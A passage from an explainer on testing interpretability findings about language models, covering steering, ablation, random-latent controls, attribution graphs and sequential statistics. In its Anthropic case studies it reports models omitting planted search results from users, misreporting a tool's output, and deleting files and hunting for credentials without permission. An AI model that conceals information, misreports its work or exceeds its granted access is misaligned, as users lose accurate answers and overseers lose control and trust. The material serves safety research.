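Steering makes it easy to overlook the first of these explanations. It usually adds the same vector at every token, whether or not the latent was active there. If activations have an average length of 40 and the team steers at a quarter of that, it adds 10 units of the latent at every token, although latent 6,118 reached only about 3 in the flagged outputs. A steering effect, like OpenAI's for the "provocative" latent, therefore shows only that a latent can cause a behaviour, not that it caused the flagged outputs.

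Subtracting a direction has the same weakness. Ablation changes nothing where the latent is off, but subtracting 10 units pushes the activation to a point the model may never reach on its own. Endorsements could then fall even if the latent didn't cause them. To connect the result to the original outputs, the team can check that the latent was active in them, cut each flagged answer just before the endorsement, ablate the latent and let the assistant continue.

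### Controls

Almost any large change to a model's activations will affect its behaviour somewhat, so the team needs to know how much endorsements change when it alters a random latent.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, describes an experiment on whether the model behaved well partly because it suspected that it was being tested. Researchers obtained directions for this suspicion from contrasting prompts and from SAE latents, then subtracted them at the model's middle layer. They used a strength of 0.25 times the average activation length, roughly the most they could apply before outputs became strange. As a baseline, they did the same with random SAE latents.

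In automated audits, subtracting the chosen directions made the model less likely to mention that it was being tested and modestly more likely to misbehave. Subtracting random latents had similar but weaker effects. In a blackmail scenario, subtracting some of the chosen directions slightly increased misaligned actions, but subtracting random ones didn't. Two other scenarios showed no change.

The sycophancy results matter most to the support team. Subtracting several of the chosen directions made the model less forceful in correcting users who believed impossible things. This is weak evidence that suspicion of being tested had been holding sycophancy down, because subtracting other chosen directions improved the model's behaviour, and the random directions used as a baseline sometimes moved the scores by as much. Anthropic concluded only that the effect of test awareness on these evaluations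 was unlikely to be severe.

#### Choosing the random latents

Random latents give a simple significance test. If the team tries 19 of them and the suspect has a larger effect than all 19, the chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 20. Testing 20 suspects at the same level with a Bonferroni correction would require 399 random latents, so it makes sense to shorten the list of suspects first.

The random latents have to match the suspected latent in size. In steering, the added vectors should have the same length. In ablation, the team should draw random latents that fire about as often and as strongly as the suspected latent on the same messages, because a latent that never fires is useless as a control.

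*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test of this kind on two small Pythia models. The researchers took the 150 most enriched latents at each of four model-layer combinations and paired each latent with the next token it was most associated with. On separate text, they subtracted the latent's contribution and measured how much the loss rose where that token came next ($\Delta L_C$) and elsewhere ($\Delta L_{\neg C}$):

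$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

A latent passed if $S$ was above 1.96 and the loss on its own token rose. Across 405 comparisons, 45% of the enriched latents passed, compared with 0.5% of controls with matched activity. The pass rate for enriched latents ranged from 24% to 58% depending on the combination. Because so few controls passed, it is very unlikely that ablation produces such specific effects by accident. The other 55% of enriched latents may still matter, since the test detects only what one latent does alone. The test also measures only the prediction of a particular next token, which is much narrower than endorsing a belief.

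#### Other comparisons

Latents with similar labels, such as those for reassuring a customer or saying "exactly", are a stricter control than random latents. If changing any one of them lowers endorsements as much as changing latent 6,118 does, the team should attribute the behaviour to agreement latents as a group rather than to latent 6,118 specifically.

The team should also try the plain difference between the average activations on flagged and comparison outputs, scaled to the same length as the latent's vector. If this direction $v$ works better than the latent, the latent is at most part of the cause. A further check removes the latent's share of it, assuming that $d_i$ has length 1:

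$$v_{\text{rest}} = v - (v \cdot d_i)\,d_i$$

If steering with $v_{\text{rest}}$ works almost as well as steering with $v$, most of the effect comes from something else that differs between the two sets.

The team should test the latent at several strengths, including ones it reaches in ordinary conversations. An effect that appears only at five times the natural strength is poor evidence about what caused the flagged outputs.

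### Two investigations at Anthropic

The Opus 4.5 card also describes a case of deception by omission. During an audit, an early snapshot of the model searched the web and received fake results saying that the company had disbanded its interpretability team. The model did not mention this to the user and gave an answer that contradicted it.

Anthropic examined the transcript with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) of about 3 million latents. A latent related to prompt injection (instructions or false information planted in a model's input) fired on the search results, and one for ignoring prompt injections fired before the reply. Latents for holding back one's true thoughts and for fake explanations were also active. A random sample of training transcripts contained more cases of the same pattern, including one in which the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals.

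The researchers also had the model continue the transcript in other voices, such as the user's or that of a document analysing the conversation. In 12 of 30 analyses of the search case, the model wrote that the reply could count as uncooperative or deceptive. The researchers concluded that the model had recognised the results as planted, that this may have informed its decision to leave them out, and that it represented the omission as concealment.

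This investigation involved no steering, so its evidence about causes is indirect. Two ablations would have made it stronger. If ablating the prompt-injection latent led the model to report the search results, that latent would be a cause of the omission. If the model still omitted the results after the latent for holding back thoughts was ablated, that latent probably reflected the decision without producing it.

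Anthropic intervened on an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview that sometimes took destructive actions in coding sessions, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete or overwriting another developer's work. The researchers cut real sessions just before a destructive action and had the model continue from there, steering it with SAE latents and with directions for emotions and personality traits. They chose these latents and directions because they seemed relevant.

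Directions for peaceful and relaxed states made destructive actions more likely, while directions for frustration, paranoia, and traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" made them less likely. The same directions changed how often the model stopped to think before acting, and Anthropic had found that such thinking generally reduced destructive actions. The researchers therefore suspect that positive emotion directions push the model to act immediately, while the others push it to consider the risk first.

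In unsteered sessions, the positive emotion directions were more active before a destructive action than before a harmless pause to think in a similar session, and the other directions were less active. This comparison connects the steering results to what happened in the original outputs, which steering alone can't do.

The card's account of this experiment mentions no random directions. However, the researchers measured each effect as the rate after adding a direction minus the rate after subtracting it, so any disturbance that is the same in both cases cancels out. Random directions would still have been useful, because some may have opposite effects when added and subtracted.

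#### When both directions reduce the behaviour

In one session, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials that it hadn't been given. An SAE latent for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. Subtracting the latent reduced the searching, and the model approached the task by ordinary means instead. Adding the latent also reduced the searching, but the model then often declared the task unsafe and refused.

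In some other settings, adding a moderate amount of such a latent increased the misbehaviour, and adding a larger amount led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that these latents represent both the forbidden act and disapproval of it. A team that tried only one large positive strength would conclude that the latent prevents the behaviour. The support team should therefore read a sample of the steered answers as well as count endorsements, because the count doesn't distinguish a refusal from a polite correction.

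The same investigation was less successful at explaining how training had changed the model. The effects of individual latents often changed during post-training, and a latent's steering effect was not clearly related to the change in its activity. For some behaviours, searching the training data for key phrases found examples that directly reinforced the behaviour.

### When removing a cause changes nothing

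Suppose latents A and B both signal that a customer wants reassurance, and later layers endorse the belief if either signal is present. The team might see this:

| Ablated | Endorsements |
|---|---|
| Neither | 60% |
| A | 57% |
| B | 58% |
| A and B | 15% |

Ablating one latent lowers endorsements by three points and ablating the other lowers them by two, but ablating both lowers them by 45. A team that tested one latent at a time would have dismissed both. Attribution can miss them too, because a small change to either one has almost no effect while the other is active.

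The same thing happens when a later part of the network that normally contributes little contributes more once an ablation removes some other signal. The dictionary can also be the cause. Guo and colleagues point out that an SAE may spread one concept over several latents, so removing one latent leaves most of the concept in place.

Testing every pair among 100 suspected latents would require 4,950 tests. The team can run fewer tests by ablating a whole group at once, such as all the agreement latents on the shortlist, and checking whether endorsements fall. If they do, the team restores the latents one at a time while keeping the rest ablated. In the example, endorsements return to 58% when only A is restored and to 57% when only B is restored, so either can sustain the behaviour without the other. Restoring a latent that doesn't contribute to the behaviour would leave the rate at 15%.

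Ablating several latents together changes the activation more than ablating one, so it is more likely to alter the output simply because the change is large. The team should compare the result with ablations of random groups that have the same number of latents and change the activation by a similar amount. Guo and colleagues checked for this problem by dividing each group's effect on the output by the size of the change to the activation, and attribution still outperformed correlation and the rank test.

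### How fragile steering is

Published steering examples tend to be striking. For instance, Templeton and colleagues set a latent for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum and asked Claude 3 Sonnet the best way to get to a nearby shop. The model's answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested how well such results hold up, using open-source SAEs for Llama 3.1. They wanted a feature to respond reliably to a concept in the input, and wanted changing the feature to change the same concept in the output. They could reproduce basic feature extraction and steering, but the steering was sensitive to the layer, steering strength and context, and thematically similar features were hard to tell apart. They conclude that current methods are often not reliable enough for safety-critical uses,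 and that researchers should focus more on predicting and controlling what models write.

Choosing latents by their effect on the output may reduce this fragility. Doing so made steering two to three times as successful for Arad and colleagues, so some of the fragility is probably due to steering with the wrong latents. But a poor choice of latents wouldn't explain why a well-chosen one works at one strength and in one context but not in another.

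For the support team, sensitivity to layer and strength mainly means that one failed attempt is not enough to rule out a latent. Sensitivity to context is a more serious problem, because an intervention that works on messages about deleted files may fail on messages about billing. The 200 test messages should therefore cover many subjects, and the team should look at the result for each subject.

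### Stopping early without fooling oneself

Interventions take time to run and grade, so the team will be tempted to check the results as they come in and stop once they are significant. With an ordinary 5% test and ten evenly spaced checks, this raises the chance of a false positive to about 19%, because random variation can produce a significant result at any check.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts methods that remain valid however often investigators look. One of them resembles a series of bets against the assumption that an intervention has no effect. For each message, the team generates one answer with the latent ablated and one without. The score $B_t$ is 1 if only the unablated answer endorses the belief, 0 if only the ablated one does, and 0.5 if they agree. If ablation has no effect, the average score is $m = 0.5$. The team starts with a capital of 1,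 which after $n$ messages becomes:

$$K_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t(B_t-m)\big)$$

The bet $\lambda_t$ may depend only on earlier results. Asiaee adjusts it during the test, but a fixed bet of 1 makes the calculation easy. Each lost endorsement multiplies the capital by 1.5, each new endorsement halves it, and ties leave it unchanged. If the ablation has no effect, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check the capital after every message and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

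Suppose the team tests latent 20,377, whose ablation lowers endorsements by 35 points. After 24 messages, 11 endorsements have disappeared, two have appeared and the other 11 pairs agree. The capital is $1.5^{11} \times 0.5^2 = 21.6$, so the team can stop. A test of this latent would take about 30 messages on average. If the team were testing 20 suspects with a Bonferroni correction, it would continue until the capital reached 400, which takes about 55 messages for a latent with an effect this large.

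A simpler method builds a confidence interval that holds at every sample size at once. For scores between 0 and 1 and an error rate of $\delta$, the margin after $n$ tests is:

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

The simpler method ignores how much the scores vary, so it needs many more samples. Its margin doubles when the score is a difference between two answers, and the team would need about 250 messages to confirm a drop of 35 points. Asiaee found a similar gap between the methods when testing which attention heads in GPT-2 Small identify the right name in a sentence. To confirm that 13 heads restored at least 90% of the behaviour on average, the betting method needed 102 samples and the simpler one needed 1,875. These experiments involved attention heads and simplified networks, not SAE latents, but the statistics require only a score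 with known limits.

The guarantee covers only the messages and the intervention the team specified. In one of Asiaee's experiments, a simplified image classifier matched the original in 98% of tests when each internal unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 56% when the chance was 50%. A steering result also applies only to the strength tested. If the team tries four strengths and reports the best, it has to correct for four tests.

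Stopping early is also less useful for ruling out a suspected latent. Ablating latent 9,041 moves endorsements only from 60% to 59%, so the capital will probably never reach 20, but the same could happen if the latent had a modest real effect and the team tested too few messages. To show that an effect is small, the team should fix the number of messages in advance. With 400 messages, the ordinary margin of error on the difference is about seven percentage points.

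## How can the analysis blame the wrong feature?

In the audit where Claude Opus 4.6 reported a tool's result of 492 as 491, Anthropic traced how the model had arrived at 491 and found evidence of a more ordinary cause than an intent to deceive the user. Anthropic ran the trace because latents for deception were active, which made deception the obvious explanation.

### Tracing one answer through the model

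An attribution graph is a map of the steps by which a model produced one token on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build it in four steps:

1. Train a dictionary of latents to stand in for the model's MLPs. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. Run the prompt and add back whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, as separate "error nodes", so that the output matches the original model's.
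3. Hold the attention patterns and the scaling in normalisation layers fixed. The input to each latent is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier latents, tokens and error nodes.
4. Calculate those contributions and drop the nodes that matter least to the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

The contribution of a source $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them:

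$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Suppose a latent for "ends in 91" has an activation of 4, and each unit of activation adds 0.9 to the model's score for the answer 491. The latent contributes 3.6 to that score. If a latent for "ends in 92" has an activation of 5, and each unit adds 0.5 to the score for 492, it contributes 2.5. The difference of 1.1 makes 491 about three times as likely as 492.

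Anthropic's graph, which used a related type of dictionary, contained two competing routes of this kind. The model worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its reply, attention to the tool's result promoted 492, but attention to the earlier calculation promoted 491 more strongly. The activity that Anthropic reports in the deception latents came on the tokens after the answer, and the model writes from left to right, so that activity can't have caused the 491.

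The graph is still only a hypothesis about the model, because it describes the dictionary's approximation of the model's computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested their graphs by intervening on the original model. For example, on a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they suppressed the latents for Texas and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

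Anthropic reports no such intervention for the tool case. If the graph is right, suppressing the "ends in 91" latents on the question should make the model report 492, and suppressing the deception latents should leave the answer at 491. Like relevance propagation, the method holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph would omit any earlier latent that turned the model's attention away from the tool's result.

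### Features that describe the behaviour

A latent can represent the behaviour under investigation without having caused it. The support team is likely to blame such a latent, because its yes-or-no measure records whether a latent fires in an answer but not where. One of the two latents that passed the team's enrichment test fired in 11 flagged outputs and no comparison outputs. Suppose it represents misleading statements. The team finds that in 10 of the 11 answers it fires only after the assistant has written that the files are gone, so it could not have caused that statement in those answers.

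To check this, the team can mark the sentence in each answer where the assistant endorses or corrects the belief, and count only the latents that fire before that sentence. The misleading-statement latent then fires in one flagged output and no comparison outputs, which gives a p-value of 0.5. This check can rule out a latent as a cause of the first endorsement, but it can't confirm that a latent is a cause, since one that fires early may have no effect.

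The later activity in Opus 4.6 is still informative. An activation oracle described the activity on the token after "491" as "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." Anthropic also had the model write the user's next message, which included doubts such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concludes from this that the model recognised the discrepancy after the fact and represented its own report as misleading. Anthropic had no evidence that the behaviour would spread to other kinds of deception, but it calls that possibility a theoretical concern.

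Another possibility is that these latents respond to any text in which a report contradicts a tool's result, whoever wrote it. Anthropic could test this by giving the model the same exchange as a document about some other assistant. If the latents fired just as strongly, that would show that the model can detect a false report, but not that it regards itself as deceptive. Either result would be useful for building a monitor, because a signal that appears one token after a false statement can still trigger a warning or a correction.

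### Errors that come from the dictionary

The deception latents probably had roughly the right label, but the team risked misreading their role. In other cases, the team goes wrong because the dictionary's latents don't correspond one for one to the model's features.

#### One concept, several latents

In feature splitting, a dictionary represents one concept with several narrower latents. Suppose the assistant has a single tendency to confirm customers' fears that they have lost something, but the dictionary has separate latents for confirming the loss of files, invoices and contacts. Of the 12 flagged outputs, the file latent fires in nine, the invoice latent in two and the contact latent in one. The team ablates the file latent, and endorsements fall from 60% to 20% on messages about files. The team wrongly concludes that the update damaged how the assistant handles questions about files.

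On messages about invoices, the same ablation leaves endorsements at 60%, so the explanation is too narrow. The team should also look for latents whose directions have high cosine similarity to that of the suspected latent, and ablate them as a group. They can also check a smaller dictionary, which has fewer latents for making such distinctions and may represent the whole tendency with one.

#### A general latent that goes quiet

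In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over part of a general one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the known ways SAEs learn features in a corrupted form. The penalty on total strength encourages absorption.

Suppose the model represents agreement as (1, 0) and the confirmation of a deletion as (0, 1). Every confirmation of a deletion is also an agreement, so its activation is (1, 1). Separate latents for the two directions would each fire at strength 1, for a total of 2. A single latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs the same activation at a strength of 1.41, so training favours it. The agreement latent then only has to fire for agreement that doesn't confirm a deletion. An encoder vector of (1, −1) achieves this, since it gives 1 for plain agreement and 0 for a confirmed deletion.

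As a result, the support team rejects both latents that carry the cause. The agreement latent fires in only the three flagged outputs that aren't about files, so it looks too rare to matter. The other latent fires in the remaining nine, but people reading its top examples label it "deleted files", and the team discards it as a topic latent.

The dot product of the activation (1, 1) and the agreement direction (1, 0) is 1, so agreement is present even though its latent is off. The team can run this calculation on every flagged output where a suspected latent is off. They can also check the comparison outputs. A true topic latent would fire just as often when the assistant corrects a customer about deleted files, whereas the absorbing latent would fire only when the assistant confirms the deletion. Setting the agreement latent to zero would do nothing in those nine answers, where it is already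 off, so the team should remove the activation's whole component along the agreement direction.

#### A cause with no latent

Sometimes the dictionary has no latent for the cause. If the dictionary for the toy plane had latents for stored files and apologising but not for agreement, an activation for agreement would switch on neither latent, and all of it would end up in the reconstruction error. The team would still get a ranked list of latents, but the one at the top would not be the cause.

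To measure how often SAEs miss features, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE 3,200 latents. In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. Four types of SAE all accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The SAEs recovered almost only the most common features. These percentages may not carry over to language models, where activations have thousands of dimensions and random directions overlap less. The bias towards common features is more worrying for the team, because a tendency that appears only when a customer is mistaken could be rare in the text the SAE was trained on.

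A missing latent is hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often chose a rhyming word before starting the line it ends, but they found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They say the model may not always plan, or their dictionary may lack latents for some of the words.

The support team can test the unexplained part directly. Let $x_1$ be the new version's activation on a token and $\hat x_1$ its reconstruction, and let $x_0$ and $\hat x_0$ be the same for the old version. The team keeps the new version's latents but swaps in the old version's error:

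$$h' = \hat x_1 + (x_0 - \hat x_0)$$

If swapping the error lowers endorsements from 60% to 25%, the dictionary has no latents for much of the change, and a difference SAE is a better tool than a longer shortlist. The error can be a large part of an activation, so the team should also swap in errors of the same size from unrelated text. If endorsements fall as much with the unrelated errors, the drop came from disrupting the model.

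#### A label that doesn't fit

A latent's label is usually a short description that a language model wrote from a few of the examples that activate the latent most strongly. Lindsey and colleagues call their own labels very rough and say they leave out considerable detail. Latent 14,702, labelled "telling customers that they have understood correctly", might instead respond to the phrase "you're right". The assistant used this phrase in most of the endorsements, but it could also use it when correcting a customer, as in "you're right to ask, but your files will stay".

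Automated scores often don't reveal this. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from up to 15 of a latent's strongest examples. A second copy then used the description to guess whether the latent fired on each of 100 texts, 50 that activated it and 50 random ones that didn't. The descriptions "you're right" and "telling customers that they have understood correctly" would both score well, because random text rarely contains either.

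A better test separates the phrase from the behaviour. The team writes 50 corrections that contain "you're right" and 50 endorsements that don't. If the latent fires in 46 of the corrections and 4 of the endorsements, it detects the phrase, and the label is wrong. The team should use examples in which the latent fires about as strongly as in the flagged outputs, since a latent's strongest examples may share a theme that its weaker ones lack.

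#### Trying a second dictionary

A second dictionary can expose several of these errors at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) compared two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B from different random starting values. The two shared only 30% of their features. Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a stable dictionary. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small model that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, while agreement between SAEs with different starting values kept rising for more than 1,000 passes.

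If latent 6,118, the leading candidate, has a close match in a second dictionary, it is less likely to be an artifact of the first. The lack of a match is weak evidence against it, because most latents in the Llama experiment had none. The team would learn more by repeating the whole search with the second dictionary and comparing the effects of ablating each dictionary's top candidates. If ablating either set lowers endorsements on the same messages, the finding doesn't depend on how one SAE divided up the activations.

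### Finding explanations in a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Without a correction for the number of brain regions tested, the standard analysis found regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, since revised) reports a similar false result for a language model that has learned nothing.

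Two methods appeared to find a mechanism for recognising sentiment in a network that had none. The network was BERT, an early language model, with its weights set to random values, and it processed 300 sentences from film reviews. The first method averaged each layer's activations over the tokens in a sentence, then tested whether the main directions of variation correlated with the review being positive or negative. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05. The second method, a simple probe trained on the activations, predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen.

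The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. Here they are with examples from the support team:

| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A latent separates the two sets of outputs by luck | Correction for multiple tests, more outputs |
| Misspecification | The team looks for one latent, but the cause involves hundreds | Measuring how much of the behaviour the explanation leaves out |
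| Non-identifiability | Two different explanations fit all the results equally well | Interventions for which they predict different outcomes |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A latent is associated with endorsements, and the team reports that it causes them | Comparison with a randomised model, or measuring what the claim is about |

Correcting for multiple tests guards only against associations that arise by chance. According to the paper, it should remove the weak correlations in random BERT. It would not remove the probe's success, because that reflects a real association. A review that contains "dull" produces different activations from one that contains "excellent", even after passing through random layers. Testing more sentences would make this association more statistically significant.

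#### Testing against randomised models

The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the model and see whether the real model gives a better result. If $T$ is the score of an explanation, such as a probe's accuracy, and there are $B$ randomised copies, the p-value is:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{real}}\}}{B+1}$$

As with the random latents that serve as controls for an intervention, 19 copies are just enough for a test at the 5% level.

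The test used 100 randomised copies and 1,000 review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but the test could not distinguish any of them from probes on the randomised copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers stood out from the copies. The other layers may still contain such information, because much of it is already present in the words and the test measures what the trained layers add.

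In a third experiment, the trained layers did clearly add information. The task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. The model's input vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the vectors passed through randomised layers. The trained model's final layers did better than the randomised ones by about 25 standard deviations.

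The support team could randomise a copy of the assistant, train an SAE on it and repeat the enrichment test on the same 24 answers. Suppose the best latent in the randomised copy responds to the word "gone" and fires in 10 flagged outputs and no comparison outputs. An equally good result in the real assistant might then reflect only the words in the answers. This control is limited because a randomised assistant writes gibberish and can't endorse anything. The old version is a better comparison for finding out what the update changed. The paper also lists partly trained versions of a model as possible controls.

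### What SAEs find in random transformers

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a similar result for SAEs from *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. As a control, they also gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a word was repeated.

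A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then judged from each description whether the right tokens were marked in a text. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between the two versions was larger in smaller models. A good automated score therefore doesn't show that a latent represents something the model learned.

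Commenters in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, argue that the scoring method explains much of the result. SAEs on random networks still produce latents that fire on a single token. These are the easiest to describe, because a description like "fires on the word 'file'" makes it simple to predict where the latent is active. One commenter points out that all three latents that Heap and colleagues gave as samples from a random network were single-token latents. Another quotes a 2023 Anthropic study in which researchers also trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-token latents but couldn't make sense of the others.

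Heap and colleagues' own data partly support the replies. They measured how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens. If $p_v$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $v$, the spread is its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

A latent that fires only on "right" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on 16 different tokens has an entropy of 4. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In randomised models it was mostly lower and didn't rise in the same way. Heap and colleagues criticise the scores, but say that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones.

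The support team can quickly check a suspected latent by measuring the entropy of its activation across words. A latent for taking the customer's side should be active on many different words. If nearly all its activation falls on "yes", the team should treat it as a latent for that word. High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is meaningful, because the latents in the control with random token vectors also had high entropy and were meaningless.

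Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. They trained some SAEs on Gemma-2-2B normally and others with part of the dictionary frozen at random values or kept close to its random start. Latents in the version kept close to its random start were nearly as easy to describe as normal ones (0.87 against 0.90) and nearly as good at detecting a concept such as sentiment (0.69 against 0.72). Using them to edit facts, such as which country a city is in, worked about as well (0.73 against 0.72).

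That version was only partly random. Each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction, which still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the start. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could still change the dictionary considerably. When the researchers froze the directions completely, editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. At one of the settings they tried, though, the best single latent still detected concepts as well as in a normal SAE. Among 73,728 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a problem with how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of SAEs themselves.

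### When several explanations fit

Randomised controls can show that an explanation is better than nothing, but they can't distinguish between two good ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as the deepest of the four failures. An explanation is identifiable if the investigator's tests could single it out given unlimited data. If they couldn't, collecting more flagged outputs won't help.

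The paper's example has the same structure as latents A and B, the two reassurance signals, either of which is enough to produce an endorsement. A common way to test an explanation is to keep the latents it names, ablate the rest and check whether the behaviour survives. The explanations "A causes it", "B causes it" and "A and B each suffice" all pass. Choosing the simplest explanation rules out the third, which is the true one, and leaves the other two tied. Nothing could break this tie, because swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged.

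A different intervention does separate them. The team takes messages in which neither latent is active and switches on one at a time:

| Explanation | Passes when the rest are ablated | Predicts endorsements when only A is on | Predicts endorsements when only B is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| B alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Either A or B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Switching on either latent produces endorsements, so only the last explanation fits. In this example the team knows which two latents to compare, but a real model may have many overlapping routes, some active only in certain conversations. The paper describes finding the right interventions as an open problem. Until the team finds them, it should report all the explanations that still fit, because naming latent A just for coming first in the search would be arbitrary.

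Records of activations and outputs are ambiguous in a different way, because many combinations of latents can predict the same flags. The paper recommends limiting explanations in advance, for example to at most three latents. This limit is an assumption, so the team should report it with the result.

### How much statistics does this need?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers the objection that the failures belong to particular methods and that better ones will fix them. It replies that most fixes so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies under other names. This reply is only partly convincing, since the choice of SAE made a large difference in the artificial data. But better dictionaries would not break the tie between A and B.

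Others hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, which researchers should try to recover. The paper accepts that this may be so, but researchers would still need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from the alternatives. Simplicity can't always distinguish them, and the paper cites experiments in which many incompatible explanations were both accurate and minimal. A third group would treat explanations as descriptive statistics, which the paper considers insufficient for claims about causes.

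The pragmatic view, that an explanation is good if it helps someone do something, best fits the support team's situation. On this view, if turning down a latent stops the endorsements, the latent is worth knowing about whether or not it caused them. The paper largely agrees, but adds that a test of usefulness also needs a control, such as random latents. But a latent that merely suppresses the endorsements won't help the team work out what to change in the training to keep the next update from causing the same problem.

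The paper's demands don't apply to exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. Much of the support team's search is exploratory. The team can pick suspect features from a dictionary of doubtful quality, follow up labels that may be wrong and look at attribution graphs for a handful of answers, as long as it tests any suspect on fresh messages before recording it in the incident log as the cause.
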